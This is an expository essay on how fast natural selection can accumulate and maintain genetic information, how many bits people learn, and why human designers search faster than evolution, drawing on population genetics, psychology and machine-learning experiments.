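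Worden says he can think of no way for sex to speed up the spread of a new type. In a sexual population, however, many types can spread at the same time. If the ten stages did not depend on each other, all of them could reach half the population within the same 130 generations, and the rate would be ten times higher. A thousand unrelated traits could also be evolving during that time. The ancient DNA from Europe and the Near East shows hundreds of places under selection, which looks much more like many types spreading at once than one after another.

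In MacKay's model, a genome with a million positions gains about 400 good ones in the first generation. These are spread over the whole genome, so the expected gain among any particular 40 positions is 0.016. Worden also argues that the model must be wrong because it would let a 40-bit trait evolve in a single generation, but this gain is far too small for that.

Worden's derivation leaves the disputed point unproven. He acknowledges that the mathematics was not rigorous, and Wei Dai quoted a passage from the 1995 paper that gives a "plausibility argument", not a proof, for its treatment of crossing (exchange between paired chromosomes). *No Speed Limit For Evolution*, a critique of the paper, adds that selection also occurs among sperm, where gene frequencies can change without any animal dying or failing to breed. The number of offspring therefore does not fully limit the amount of selection.

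### A general bound

Hledík, Barton and Tkačik (2022), in *Accumulation and maintenance of information in evolution*, proved a limit that does not depend on how genes combine. They define information by comparing evolution with and without selection. Imagine many copies of a population that all start in the same state and evolve under the same conditions. Without selection, the copies drift apart at random. Selection makes some outcomes more likely than they would be by drift and mutation alone, and the information is the size of that difference:

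D = Σ ψ(u) log₂[ψ(u)/φ(u)]

Here u is a possible outcome, ψ(u) is its probability with selection, and φ(u) is its probability without. If selection fixes one of four DNA bases that would otherwise be equally likely, D is two bits. If it only makes that base somewhat more likely, D is a fraction of a bit. The outcome u can be the state of the whole population, or the genotype or phenotype of one member. The phenotype never contains more of this information than the genotype, and the genotype never contains more than the population.

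The limit depends on how unequally individuals reproduce. If x is the frequency of a genotype and w its fitness divided by the population's average, the cost of selection is C = Σ x w log₂w, summed over all genotypes. When everyone has the same fitness, C is zero. When half the population has twice the average number of offspring and the other half has none, C is one bit. In each generation,

gain in D ≤ kNC

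where N is the population size and k is 1 for asexual reproduction and 2 for sexual reproduction in which both parents undergo selection.

Dropping the factor kN from the new limit gives the older ones. When the load is small, C is at most about L/ln 2, which is Kimura's rate. If the best pair could rear all n of its offspring, the highest relative fitness would be n/2, and C could not exceed Worden's log₂(n/2). In a population of 10,000, the new limit is therefore up to 20,000 times higher than the old ones.

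Kimura and Worden arrived at stricter limits because they treated the spread of a variant as deterministic. Hledík and colleagues give the example of a variant that starts as a single copy in a population of 100 and has a 1% chance of reaching fixation by drift alone. If only its carrier may reproduce, the variant takes over in one generation. This adds log₂100, or 6.6 bits, at a cost of selection of 6.6, or one bit per unit of cost. A 1% advantage instead raises the chance of fixation from 1% to about 2.3%. This adds only 0.009 bits, but the total cost is about 0.00009, so each unit of cost yields roughly 95 bits. Weak selection is more efficient because drift carries the variant most of the way and selection only shifts the odds of the final result. Most of the cost of strong selection comes from forcing the population along a path it would almost never have taken by itself.

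The theorem refutes the claim that one bit per generation is a limit for all populations. It holds with linked genes, epistasis and selection that changes over time, so it covers the cases that Worden thought MacKay had ignored. But it gives only an upper limit, and actual gains can be far below it. If selection is strong, changes direction or only removes new harmful mutations, some individuals still leave fewer offspring than others, but the population does not gain the information. The theorem also does not show whether gene effects in a given species are additive enough for it to come close to MacKay's rate.

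Hledík and colleagues calculate that for humans, with an effective population of 10,000 and a cost of 0.03, the limit is 600 bits per generation, enough to specify a tenth of the human genome in a million generations. They think it unlikely that this happened, since some selection was probably strong and some probably reversed earlier gains.

### Keeping information despite mutation

A genome also has to keep the information it has gained, because copying errors damage it in every generation. In his 2007 essay *Natural Selection's Speed Limit and Complexity Bound*, Yudkowsky tried to calculate how much a mammal can keep. He started from the principle of "one mutation, one death". In the long run, selection has to remove harmful mutations as fast as copying errors introduce them, and a mild mutation spreads to more individuals before it causes a death. Every useful base should therefore take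 up the same share of selection, however important it is. If mammals have about one bit of selection per generation and one error per 100 million bases, they can maintain about 100 million useful bases. At two bits per base, that is 25 megabytes, or about a thirtieth of the human genome.

Yudkowsky then wrote a simulation to check the argument, and the results contradicted it. In the program, each pair of parents had four children, and the better half of the population survived. Wei Dai rewrote it to run faster and tried a range of mutation rates with 1,000 individuals and 1,000 positions per genome. The number of working positions was proportional to 1/u², where u is the mutation rate per position, and not to 1/u as Yudkowsky's argument implied. By that argument, the limit at a mutation rate of 0.5% would be 200 working positions, but the simulated population kept about 947. When another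 participant removed sexual reproduction from the program, the number fell by about two thirds and became proportional to 1/u.

The argument fails because one death can remove many mutations. According to a summary on the wiki of LessWrong, the site where the essay appears, selection is more likely to eliminate individuals with more harmful mutations, so each one eliminated removes an above-average number. If individuals carry M harmful mutations on average, the standard deviation is about √M, and removing the worse half of the population lowers the average by roughly √M. If a genome has G useful positions, each mutating at rate u per generation, each individual gains uG new mutations on average. The population is in balance when uG is about √M. Since M cannot be larger than G, the largest genome that selection can maintain is proportional to 1/u². Yudkowsky withdrew the 25-megabyte figure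 but still believed that some limit exists, because nobody observes species gaining thousands of bits per generation.

The computer scientist Chris Watkins derived the same law independently in 2008, using a thought experiment about a prisoner called Alice. She can send messages only by breeding fruit flies in her cell and releasing them. Her friend Bob catches a single fly, reads its genome and decodes the message. The information selection can maintain in a genome is the length of the longest message Alice can send reliably. Watkins calculated in *Selective Breeding analysed as a Communication Channel* that with sexual reproduction this is about 0.115/u² bits. For a mutation rate u of one in 100 million, it comes to about 10¹⁵ bits, far more than the 6 billion the human genome could hold at two bits per base. Without sex, Alice can send only about (log N)/u bits.

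To reach the higher figure, Alice needs very long genomes in which selection only slightly favours one version of each position, and a population of at least 1/(4u), or 25 million flies at this mutation rate. Watkins compares such genomes to error-correcting codes, which spread a message over many symbols so that it survives if some are damaged. In the discussion of Yudkowsky's essay, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson had suggested that a genome could escape the 25-megabyte limit with such a code, but he doubted that evolution had found one. Watkins's result suggests that sexual populations could get part of the benefit without any special machinery.

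Smaller populations can also benefit. Hledík and colleagues simulated 40 individuals with 1,000 genes, each with a good and a bad version that differed in fitness by 1%. No single gene was reliably in its good state, and each contributed less than a tenth of a bit, but the population maintained 88 bits in total at a cost of 0.0012 per generation. They found that under weak selection with free recombination, a population can maintain up to about N/u bits per unit of cost, as long as Nu is small. Under strong selection the figure is about 0.7/u, which is close to Yudkowsky's. They have not proved a general result for maintenance, and linkage, epistasis and strong selection all reduce the amount. With human values for N and u, though, N/u is a trillion bits, so genome size probably limits the information more tightly than mutation does.

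### Why counting selected sites misleads

Limits of this kind do not establish how much information selection has actually put into a genome. The usual way to estimate this is to count the sites where a change would reduce fitness and assign two bits to each. *How Can We Measure the Information Created by Natural Selection?* (Peck and Waxman, 2025) reports that at least 7% of the human genome is under such selection, which amounts to about 49 megabytes, or the text of some 80 books. This is about twice Yudkowsky's limit. His limit was rough, but it applied to exactly these sites, so the count is further evidence against the limit.

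Peck and Waxman regard such counts as unreliable and show why with two extreme cases of the NK model. They consider a bacterium with 5 million sites that starts with a random genome and evolves one beneficial mutation at a time until it reaches a peak.

If the sites do not interact, the population reaches the best possible genome. About three quarters of the sites change, and the final genome contains the full 10 million bits. If every site interacts with every other, the population gets stuck on a local peak after about ln(3 × 5,000,000), or 17, beneficial mutations. Only one site in 300,000 has changed, and the rest of the genome is still as random as at the start. But changing any single site would now reduce fitness, so the usual count still gives 10 million bits.

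Peck and Waxman propose a measure that comes within four bits of log₂(Ω/Q), where Ω is the number of possible types of organism and Q is the number that are at least as fit as the one observed. This is optimisation power with fitness as the ordering. In the case without interactions, it gives 10 million bits, because only one genome is as good as the final one. In the other case, a random landscape, the final genome is better than its 15 million neighbours. That typically puts it in about the top 15-millionth of all genomes, which amounts to some 24 bits. Real genomes are somewhere between these extremes. But the measure requires knowing or estimating how many alternatives would be at least as fit, which is far harder than counting conserved sites.

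### How much new design is in the human brain?

Worden used his limit to argue that the human brain contains very little design that other primates lack. Animals have had brains for more than 500 million years, or about 100 million generations. If a species gains at most about one bit per generation, and a tenth of that goes into the brain, no animal brain can contain more than about 10 million bits of inherited design. The rapid growth of the human brain took only about 2 million years, less than 1% of that time. Worden concludes that humans share about 99% of their brain design with other primates and differ mainly in having more of the same neural circuits.

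He equates 2 million years with 10,000 generations, which would make a human generation 200 years long. With 28-year generations, 2 million years is about 71,000 generations. At a tenth of a bit per generation, that still adds only about 7,000 bits, or less than 0.1% of 10 million, so the correction is not enough to support his opponents' view.

A more serious flaw in the percentage is that it treats ten million bits as the amount of information in an ancestral brain, when that figure is only the maximum. If much of the selection in those 500 million years went into repairing damage or replacing old adaptations with new ones, the ancestral brain contained less, and the human addition would be a larger share of the total.

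Worden's limit is also far stricter than the one Hledík and colleagues proved. Their illustrative ceiling of 600 bits per generation, over 71,000 generations, would allow more than 40 million bits for the whole organism. Nobody has shown that human ancestors gained anything close to that, but this kind of arithmetic cannot rule out a substantial redesign. A better reason to expect few new brain structures is that interdependent parts have to evolve in sequence, and 2 million years is a short time for that. Even so, a small amount of new design could have a large effect. For example, a few mutations that prolonged brain growth before birth could produce billions more nerve cells while adding very few bits.

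Worden also applies his argument to language. In 2014 the linguist Noam Chomsky and several colleagues proposed that human grammar depends on one operation, called merge, which combines two expressions into a larger one and can be repeated without limit. They proposed that it appeared in a single rapid event within the past 200,000 years. Worden supposes that merge required 24 bits of new design. In a breeding population of about 10,000, the chance that somebody has all 24 by luck is about one in 2,000. But 200,000 years is about 7,000 generations, and if each were an independent draw, three or four people would be expected to have the right combination. The draws are not independent, because children resemble their parents, but the calculation is too rough to exclude the event. Worden adds that fewer than 24 bits would be remarkably little for such an important ability. That remark is hard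 to reconcile with his own conclusion that language needed little new brain design.

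## How fast do people learn, and how much of that speed is inherited?

Geneticists measure the information that selection adds to a genome in bits per generation. Psychologists and neuroscientists also use bits to measure information in people, usually per second, and their estimates range from about 0.02 to about 50 bits. The range is wide mainly because some researchers measure the information in people's actions and others measure how much people still know later.

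### Bits of behaviour

Zheng and Meister (2024), in *The Unbearable Slowness of Being*, put the rate of human behaviour at about 10 bits per second. A fast typist produces 120 words a minute, or about 10 characters a second. English is so predictable that each character carries only about one bit, which gives 10 bits per second. Typists depend on this predictability and slow down sharply when the text is random. *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?* (2026) explains that the measure counts only differences that change the outcome of the task. Hitting a key harder, or blinking between two keystrokes, doesn't change the text, so it isn't counted.

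Slow fingers could explain the typist's result, so Zheng and Meister also looked at tasks in which people take in information first and act on it afterwards. In one contest, players study a scrambled Rubik's cube and then solve it blindfolded. A record holder needed about 5.5 seconds to take in one of roughly 2⁶⁵ possible arrangements, or 11.8 bits per second. Another champion memorised the order of a shuffled deck of cards in 12.74 seconds, or 17.7 bits per second. The record for memorising random binary digits is 1,467 in five minutes, or 4.9 bits per second.

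*Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* (2026) calls the figure of 10 bits per second contested. Speech carries about 39 bits per second across 17 languages, regardless of speaking rate, and Zheng and Meister themselves list 28 to 45 for reading and 30 to 50 for recognising objects. These estimates depend heavily on how predictable the analyst assumes the material is. "Tens of bits per second" is probably a safer summary, though that is still tiny compared with what the senses deliver. The colour-sensitive cells of one eye can transmit about 1.6 billion bits per second, nearly all of which has no effect on what the person does.

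### Bits of memory

A typist can copy a page and remember none of it, so these rates are a poor measure of learning. In 1986 the psychologist Thomas Landauer estimated how much people retain. *How Many Bytes in Human Memory?* (Merkle, 1988) describes his method. Landauer analysed experiments in which people read text, looked at pictures or listened to words and music, then took sensitive tests, such as multiple-choice questions, minutes or days later. He often compared their scores with those of people who had never encountered the material, to remove the effect of good guessing. Dividing the amount remembered by the study time gave about two bits per second for every kind of material. Over a lifetime that adds up to somewhat more than a billion bits, if people forget little after the last test. The estimate leaves out skills such as riding a bicycle. A detailed critique appeared in 1988,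 and Landauer replied that he had estimated how much people remember, not their underlying capacity.

Mollica and Piantadosi (2019), in *Humans store about 1.5 megabytes of information during language acquisition*, estimated what an English speaker has to learn by the age of 18. They defined the information learned as a fall in uncertainty:

ΔH = H[R] − H[R|D]

Here R is the correct description of some part of the language, such as its word meanings. H[R] is the learner's initial uncertainty about R, and H[R|D] is the uncertainty left after hearing the data D. Their best guesses are as follows.

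| Part of the language | Bits |
|---|---|
| Speech sounds | 750 |
| Sound sequences of words | 400,000 |
| Meanings of words | 12,000,000 |
| How common words are | 80,000 |
| Grammar of sentences | 697 |

The total is about 12.5 million bits, or nearly 2,000 a day, an average of 0.02 bits per second. The figure for meanings is very rough. It assumes 40,000 words and idioms, each occupying a small region in a space of 300 dimensions, at one bit per dimension. The formula behind it leaves out a factor of two, because the uncertainty of a bell curve depends on its variance, not its standard deviation. Correcting this would give about 24 million bits for meanings, still below Mollica and Piantadosi's upper limit of 40 million.

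Mollica and Piantadosi's lower limit shows how strongly such figures depend on what the learner starts with. If children are born with all 40,000 concepts and only have to match them to words, they must pick one of 40,000! possible pairings. That takes about 554,000 bits, less than a twentieth of the best guess. The figure for grammar, 697 bits, is small for a similar reason. Mollica and Piantadosi took 111 textbook sentences and counted the ways to group each sentence's words into pairs within pairs. A three-word sentence allows two groupings, so learning the right one takes one bit. But a learner who already expects sentences to have this structure knows a good deal about grammar before hearing any, and the figure excludes that knowledge.

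### Comparing the figures with the genome

| What is counted | Bits |
|---|---|
| All connections in a human brain, at 5 bits each | 5 × 10¹⁴ |
| 10 bits per second for 100 years without sleep | 3 × 10¹⁰ |
| The whole human genome, at 2 bits per base | 6 × 10⁹ |
| Landauer's estimate of lifetime memory | a little over 10⁹ |
| The 7% of the genome known to be under selection | 4 × 10⁸ |
| Knowledge of a first language | 1.2 × 10⁷ |

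Zheng and Meister use the first three figures to argue that the brain has room for about 10,000 times more information than genes and experience together could supply. They answer the objection that the senses might shape the brain without passing through attention with an experiment on kittens. Kittens raised among vertical stripes saw lines within a range of about 40 degrees instead of the usual 180, and this changed the wiring of their visual cortex. Even if a kitten's brain had absorbed the new range perfectly, it would have gained only log₂(180/40), or about two bits. The example covers only summary statistics of this kind, so it does not exclude richer unconscious learning, but it does show that a large physical change in the brain can come from learning very few bits.

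In genes, too, a small amount of information can have a large effect. A single base can alter a rule that the body applies at thousands of places, whereas the order of a shuffled deck takes 226 bits to specify and has no use outside a memory contest. A number of bits measures how far something has narrowed a particular set of alternatives. These are possible texts for the typist, possible languages for the child and possible base sequences for the genome, and bits counted for one set can't be converted into bits for another.

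A child gains 12 million bits of English in 18 years, while the previous section's illustrative ceiling for human evolution was 600 bits per generation. These rates are not directly comparable, because the child is mostly copying what other people already know. The genetic counterpart of copying is conception, when an embryo receives up to six billion bits at once. A fair comparison with selection would need the rate at which people produce knowledge that nobody had before, which none of these estimates measures.

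### What prior knowledge contributes to speed

A prior is what a learner assumes or tends to try before seeing evidence on the task. Dubey, Agrawal and colleagues (2018), in *Investigating Human Priors for Playing Video Games*, measured how much people rely on their priors. They built a game in which a figure has to climb ladders, avoid enemies and spikes, fetch a key and reach a door. They then changed the game's appearance so that players' priors would not help, but kept the layout and the shortest solution the same. A different group of 120 people played each version, with no information about the goal.

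| Version | Average minutes | Average deaths |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 1.8 | 3.3 |
| Ladders need an unusual sequence of keys | 3.6 | 6 |
| Objects look like plain blocks | 4.3 | 11.1 |
| Empty space looks like platforms and ladders | 4.7 | 10.7 |
| Objects have misleading looks, such as enemies drawn as coins | 6.1 | 13.7 |
| Empty space is disguised, and no two platforms look alike | 7.6 | 14.8 |
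| Plain blocks sit among many decoy blocks of different colours | 7.7 | 20.2 |
| All these visual cues are gone | 20 | 40 |

In the original game, nearly everyone fetched the key before going to the door. When the key and door were both plain blocks, only 42 of 120 players did. When all visual cues were removed, players moved almost at random and took 11 times as long. The true slowdown is probably larger, because many people gave up on this version and the slowest players were presumably among them.

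To check whether the altered games were simply harder to see, Dubey and colleagues gave a smaller game to a program that learned by trial and error with no knowledge of keys or ladders. Disguising the objects or the empty space made no significant difference to it. It took about twice as long when similar things no longer looked alike, but it had a built-in preference for visual similarity. On another pair of small games, people needed about 3,000 key presses with the normal graphics and 6,500 with the disguised ones, while the program needed about four million with either. Even after losing many of their cues, people needed only about one six-hundredth as many key presses as this 2017 program, but they still knew that things fall, that arrow keys move a figure and that games have goals.

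The study measures prior knowledge from every source, and some of it is plainly learned, such as the knowledge that keys open doors. Dubey and colleagues point out that the most valuable priors appear earliest in childhood. Infants treat objects as separate, connected wholes at about two months and group things by similarity at three to five months, but recognise individual objects quickly only at 18 to 24 months. This suggests that selection supplied at least a strong disposition to see the world as made of objects, although infants can also learn something in two months. The ranking covers only a few priors, so the match between their value and how early they appear could be a coincidence.

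Strong priors can also mislead people. In another game, players saw a robot and a princess, assumed that reaching the princess was the goal, and went straight to her. A program that moved at random collected almost four times as much reward, because it found prizes hidden in the empty space.

### A genome too small to describe the brain

If selection supplies useful priors, they have to fit into the genome. The roundworm *C. elegans* has 302 neurons, and its genome could easily hold a complete table of their connections. The human cortex has about 10 billion neurons, and such a table would take at least 10¹⁵ bits, some hundred thousand times more than the genome can hold. Zador (2019), in *A critique of pure learning*, calls this mismatch the genomic bottleneck. The genome must therefore contain rules for wiring instead of a complete table. A rule as simple as "connect to your four nearest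 neighbours" can specify a grid of any size.

Zador argues that most animal behaviour comes from these inherited rules. A colt walks within hours of birth and a spider hunts from birth, which leaves almost no time for learning. Related species of deer mice dig burrows of different shapes, and young mice raised by another species still dig like their biological parents. Animals that are competent at birth are more likely to survive their first weeks and can breed sooner, so selection favours innate skill as long as the world stays the same. Learning is useful when details vary. A fruit-eating animal may inherit a tendency to look for trees, but it has to learn where the local ones are. Innate abilities and learning often work together. Young rats form a mental map the first time they explore outside the nest, using brain cells that are ready to represent places, but experience determines which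 places the cells represent.

The genome is small, but it could specify either a general way of learning or a set of particular skills, so its size does not settle which matters more. In an answer to CuriousApe11's question *Natural Selection vs Gradient Descent* (2023), the researcher Steven Byrnes holds that evolution has mostly designed an algorithm for learning within a lifetime. He contrasts this view with that of psychologists such as Steven Pinker, Leda Cosmides and John Tooby, who give such learning a smaller role.

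Shuvaev, Lachi and colleagues (2024), in *Encoding innate ability through a genomic bottleneck*, tested whether so much compression is possible without losing the skill. They trained an artificial neural network, whose knowledge lies in the strengths of its connections, to recognise handwritten digits. A second network, 322 times smaller, served as its genome. Given the labels of any two neurons, it produced the strength of the connection between them. The researchers repeatedly trained the large network, fitted the small one to the resulting connections, and used the small one to build a new large network. In the end, a new network recognised 94% of digits before any training, compared with 10% for a random network and 98% for a fully trained one. On colour photographs of ten kinds of object, with 92-fold compression, a new network scored 76% before training, compared with 89% for a fully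 trained one.

The photograph networks' inherited connections started them at a higher level, but they then improved at the same rate as random networks that had reached that level by training. On a new task, reading house numbers, networks that inherited connections for photographs learned in about one round of training instead of 20. But networks that inherited connections for handwritten digits were slightly slower than random networks at learning to recognise clothing, as if they first had to unlearn the digits. *Distilling a Modular Reservoir Through a Genomic Bottleneck* (2026) extended the method to networks with feedback loops and again found solutions that were far more compressed and performed equally well.

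These experiments show that a small genome can encode a good deal of skill, but not that natural selection could find such a genome. Shuvaev and colleagues passed the results of each round of training back into the small network, which amounts to inheriting acquired skills. They acknowledge that this is biologically unrealistic and say they chose it for efficiency.

### How learning can guide selection

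Learning can affect which genes spread, even though animals do not pass on what they learn through their genes. The psychologist James Mark Baldwin proposed this in 1896, and biologists later named it the Baldwin effect. *How Learning Can Guide Evolution* (Hinton and Nowlan, 1987) demonstrated it with a simulation. Each simulated organism has 20 switches, representing possible brain connections, and only one of the 2²⁰ (about a million) combinations of settings is useful. A separate gene controls each switch. Variant 1 of the gene permanently sets the switch correctly, 0 permanently sets it wrongly, and ? leaves it to learning.

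According to *How to Shift Bias*, a later account of the experiment, the population had 1,000 members, and each gene began as 1, 0 or ? with probabilities of 25%, 25% and 50%. An organism made up to 1,000 random guesses at its ? switches and stopped if it hit on the good combination. Its fitness was 1 + 19n/1000, where n is the number of guesses it had left. Someone born with the whole combination therefore scored 20, and someone who never found it scored 1. For organisms with no wrong genes, the odds work out like this:

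| Switches left to learning | Chance of success | Average fitness |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.1% | 1.01 |
| 15 | 3% | 1.3 |
| 13 | 11% | 2.1 |
| 10 | 62% | 7.9 |
| 5 | almost 100% | 19.4 |
| 0 | no guessing needed | 20 |

Learning lets selection favour partly correct genotypes, because each additional correct gene improves the odds of success. Without learning, a genotype with 19 correct genes has no advantage over one with none. Learning helps only genotypes with no wrong genes, since a single wrong gene makes success impossible. In the first generation, about three organisms in 1,000 meet this condition, typically with 13 or so switches left to learning. Overall, about one organism in 1,800 succeeds, so the chance of at least one success in the first generation is better than 40%. If every gene were a fixed 1 or 0, the chance would be 0.1%.

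Once an organism in Hinton and Nowlan's simulation succeeds, its genes spread quickly, and average fitness reached about 11.6 after 50 generations. Their runs without learning never succeeded. Mating makes success harder to pass on for organisms that cannot learn, because a perfect genotype that mates with an ordinary one almost never has a perfect child. A learner's child can make up for some missing genes by guessing. Learning also weakens selection once genes set most of the switches correctly. Fixing the last five genetically raises fitness by only 3%, so some of them tend to stay "?", which leaves them to be set by learning.

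Learning reduces the number of organisms needed in Hinton and Nowlan's simulation, but not the number of trials. Fifty generations of 1,000 organisms make up to 50 million guesses, while checking every combination once would take about a million. Hinton and Nowlan anticipate this objection, arguing that a guess takes far less time and energy than raising a new organism. That is true of a rat trying a new path, but less so of a learner that can die of a mistake.

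*Phenotypic Plasticity, the Baldwin Effect, and the Speeding up of Evolution* (2014) argues that the speed-up is an illusion and that ordinary population genetics can solve the puzzle without learning. The simulation's small, randomly mating population certainly matters. A million random genotypes would have about a 61% chance of containing the perfect one at the start. If it were present and the population reproduced asexually, its 20-fold advantage would take it to fixation in about nine generations. The simulation therefore proves that learning can help selection, but not that learning is necessary.

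Learning is also only one way to create a slope. Houghton (2024), in *Cooperation as well as learning*, argues that cooperation can guide evolution too. Either can work if it means that an incomplete set of the right genes gives some advantage. Hinton and Nowlan accepted that their single useful combination was an extreme case. They wrote that biologists who think natural fitness landscapes already have gentle slopes have little reason to care about the Baldwin effect. The landscapes measured so far often have accessible peaks, which makes the effect less necessary in general, though it could still matter for behaviour that is useless until complete.

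### Can the credit be divided?

In the simulation, an organism with ten correct genes and ten switches left to learning inherits exactly ten bits of the solution and has to find the other ten. Its fitness cannot be divided between genes and learning in the same way. Average fitness would be 1.02 with the ten correct genes and a single random setting of the other switches, and 1.01 with no correct genes and all 20 switches left to learning. With both the ten correct genes and learning, it is 7.9. Almost the whole gain requires both, so whichever is added second appears to account for nearly all of it. The learner also has to recognise the good combination of switches when it finds it. Hinton and Nowlan point out that this ability must exist before the Baldwin effect can start, so selection has contributed to the learned half as well.

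In real organisms, genes and experience seldom act on the same switches, so even dividing the information between them is harder. *The Multi-Causal Basis of Developmental Potential Construction* calls genetic "encoding" a metaphor, because even making a protein from a gene depends on the right conditions in and around the cell. Narrower questions about the source of a difference can still be answered. The fostered deer mice show that the difference between two species' burrows comes from their genes. A child of Finnish speakers who grows up among English speakers learns English, so the information that distinguishes English from Finnish comes from experience. But how fast the child learns English depends on how well inherited and earlier learned expectations fit the language, and no one has found a way to work out what share of that speed is due to selection.

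## What lets a human designer search faster than natural selection?

Prior knowledge helps people most when they can use it before they act. In *Evolutions Are Stupid (But Work Anyway)*, Yudkowsky writes that programmers, unlike natural selection, design one part in anticipation of another, change interdependent parts together, go straight to the part causing trouble, and learn from a single test. He adds that he doesn't know the whole explanation and guesses that science doesn't either.

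An invented example shows roughly how much time each ability can save. A village needs a hand pump with five parts: a cylinder, a piston, two valves and a handle. Each part comes in ten versions, which makes 100,000 possible pumps, and only one of them works. Building and testing a pump takes a day, so someone who tried them in random order would need 50,000 days on average, or about 137 years. Real problems are usually easier, because a half-right design often has some use.

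### Testing designs before building them

*The Role of Language in Intelligence* (Dennett, 1994) sorts organisms by how they find good behaviour. Darwinian creatures are born with fixed behaviour, which improves only because those with worse designs die or leave fewer young. Skinnerian creatures, named after the psychologist B. F. Skinner, try out actions and repeat the ones that bring rewards. Popperian creatures try actions in imagination first, which in the words of the philosopher Karl Popper "permits our hypotheses to die in our stead". Gregorian creatures, named after the psychologist Richard Gregory, also think with tools that others have designed, including words. Dennett developed the sequence in two later books, and *Towers and Trees* (Godfrey-Smith, 2025) describes its levels as different ways of realising one Darwinian pattern. All four kinds of creature produce candidates and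 discard the bad ones, but a Darwinian creature can die from a mistake that a Popperian creature would reject after a moment's thought.

A Skinnerian pump builder would need the full 137 years, but a Popperian builder who can work out in ten minutes whether a pump would function could do 50,000 calculations in less than three years of eight-hour days. To do this, the builder's mind must contain a good deal of information about water, leather and iron. This inner model only has to favour, more often than not, the actions that would succeed in reality. Dennett stresses that it cannot be a replica of the world, since an imaginary stove, for example, doesn't burn anyone.

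Animals can build impressive structures without such a model. Dennett describes an experiment in which a researcher played recordings of running water to beavers through loudspeakers, and the beavers plastered them with mud. Their inherited routine builds good dams as long as the sound of running water comes from a leak, but it fails when the sound comes from something else.

Natural selection compares real organisms, whereas a planner compares descriptions of possible designs. To find a good pump, for example, people could make several and test them, or they could compare designs on paper and build only the best one. Both searches can follow exactly the same procedure. Comparing designs on paper requires a theory of pumps, but people can develop it before they know what they will need, and can use it again for other tasks. If the theory takes 100 days to work out, the time it saves makes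 up for this after about a hundred designs, and the next village can use it without repeating the work. But a theory can also introduce errors. If the builder forgets that leather swells in water, the calculations will rule out the one piston that fits, whereas a test of the real pump would have found it.

### Ruling out whole classes of designs

A good designer can shorten the three years of calculation by using general rules to exclude most of the 100,000 pumps without considering each one. Suppose the piston must be exactly one size smaller than the cylinder. Only 9 of the 100 possible pairs satisfy this rule. If half of the valves open upwards and half downwards, and both valves in the pump must open upwards, only a quarter of the valve pairs remain. Together, these two rules leave 2,250 candidates, which the builder can check in 47 days.

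Kardeş, Krakauer and Grochow (2025), in *Physical Complexity of a Cognitive Artifact*, measured savings of this kind on the Soma Cube, a puzzle in which seven blocky pieces fit together into a 3 × 3 × 3 cube. It has 240 solutions, not counting rotations and reflections, and on average about 29 possible moves from each position. They wrote programs that used different strategies and calculated the effective branching factor, b*, from the total number of positions N that a program generated:

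1 + b* + (b*)² + … + (b*)⁶ = N

Halving b* from 10 to 5 cuts the number of positions from about 1.1 million to fewer than 20,000.

The simplest program put pieces in random empty places and backtracked when it got stuck. Others filled the cube in a fixed order or from the bottom layer up, as people tend to do because of gravity. Two additions improved the search most. Pruning rejected any arrangement with an enclosed gap of one or two small cubes, since every piece contains at least three. The program also stored landmarks, which are partial arrangements it had already found to lead to many solutions. Finding the landmarks took time beforehand, as making a map does.

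Kardeş and colleagues compare pruning to human inference and landmarks to chunking, in which experts treat a familiar combination as a single unit. They tested only programs, so their results show how much search these strategies can save, but not how much people rely on them. Natural selection has no equivalent of the rule about gaps, so a type of mutation that has repeatedly ruined a protein can still occur in the next generation, and selection has to remove it again.

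### Changing several parts together

Suppose the village grows and its pump needs a wider cylinder. The pump would stop working if only the cylinder were widened, because water would leak past the old piston, and it would jam if only the piston were widened. The changes are an improvement only when made together, and a designer makes both because the same reason calls for each.

Random changes to a protein seldom combine well. *Enriching productive mutational paths accelerates enzyme evolution* (Patsch, Schwander and colleagues, 2024) reports that 30 to 50% of single changes are harmful and as few as 1% are beneficial. If 40% are harmful and the effects are independent, five random changes have an 8% chance of all being harmless, and ten have a 0.6% chance. According to *Simultaneous enhancement of multiple functional properties using evolution-informed protein design*, protein engineers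 who rely on random mutation make few changes at a time for this reason.

*Evolution through Large Models* (Lehman, Jain and colleagues, 2022) compared random and informed changes to computer code. The researchers put up to five bugs into a short function that checks whether an odd number of its four inputs are 1. Four of the bugs were wrong variable names and the fifth was a wrong number, and a single mutation had to repair them all. The success rate of random mutation, which genetic programming uses to evolve programs, fell exponentially with the number of bugs, and in 100,000 attempts it never fixed all five. The paper also tested a small language model, a program that predicts text, which had learned from changes that human programmers had made to their code. It could fix all five bugs, and its success rate fell noticeably only with the fifth, the wrong number.

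The test was hard for random mutation because partial repairs did not raise the score. If each repaired bug had raised it, selection could have fixed the bugs one at a time. Coordinated change therefore has the greatest advantage where the intermediate steps are useless or harmful.

### Finding the fault and learning from one case

If the builder can inspect each part of a failed pump and see whether it did its job, he needs at most 50 tests, ten for each part, instead of having to search 100,000 combinations. Natural selection can't test each part separately, because it depends on how many offspring the whole organism leaves. Recombination partly makes up for this by putting the same variant into many different bodies, so that the effects of the other genes average out, but this takes many lives, while the builder needs only one inspection.

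Suppose the finished pump cracks on the first freezing night. The builder concludes that water left in the cylinder expanded, and drills a drain hole in every later pump. One failure is enough only because the builder already knows what freezing does to water. Without that knowledge, the builder could draw many other lessons from the crack, such as not to use the new handle. In a population of 100,000 animals, by comparison, a single death changes the frequency of a variant by at most 0.001 percentage points, whatever the cause.

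Other villages can then copy the pump in a day. To illustrate how genes spread without such copying, Yudkowsky imagines a Henry Ford who has to build one car, sell it, buy the parts for 1.01 more cars, and repeat this until he has a million.

### Could an hour's work beat a billion years?

Yudkowsky also recalls the biologist Cynthia Kenyon remarking at a dinner that a single graduate student can do in an hour what evolution could not do in a billion years. The remark was casual, with no calculation behind it. If it is true, speed of thought would not be the reason, because a billion years contains almost nine trillion hours and evolution tests many organisms at once.

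A human designer could search faster than natural selection when several changes have to happen together. In a population of a million that breeds once a year, suppose any particular mutation occurs in about one birth in 100 million. Over a billion years, or 10¹⁵ births, the chance that two particular mutations newly arise in the same individual is about 10%, and for three it is about one in a billion. A student can write down a gene with all three changes and order it within the hour. The comparison holds only if each change alone is so harmful that it disappears before the next one arrives. If the changes are harmless on their own, they can accumulate separately, and populations of microbes are large enough to get many more chances.

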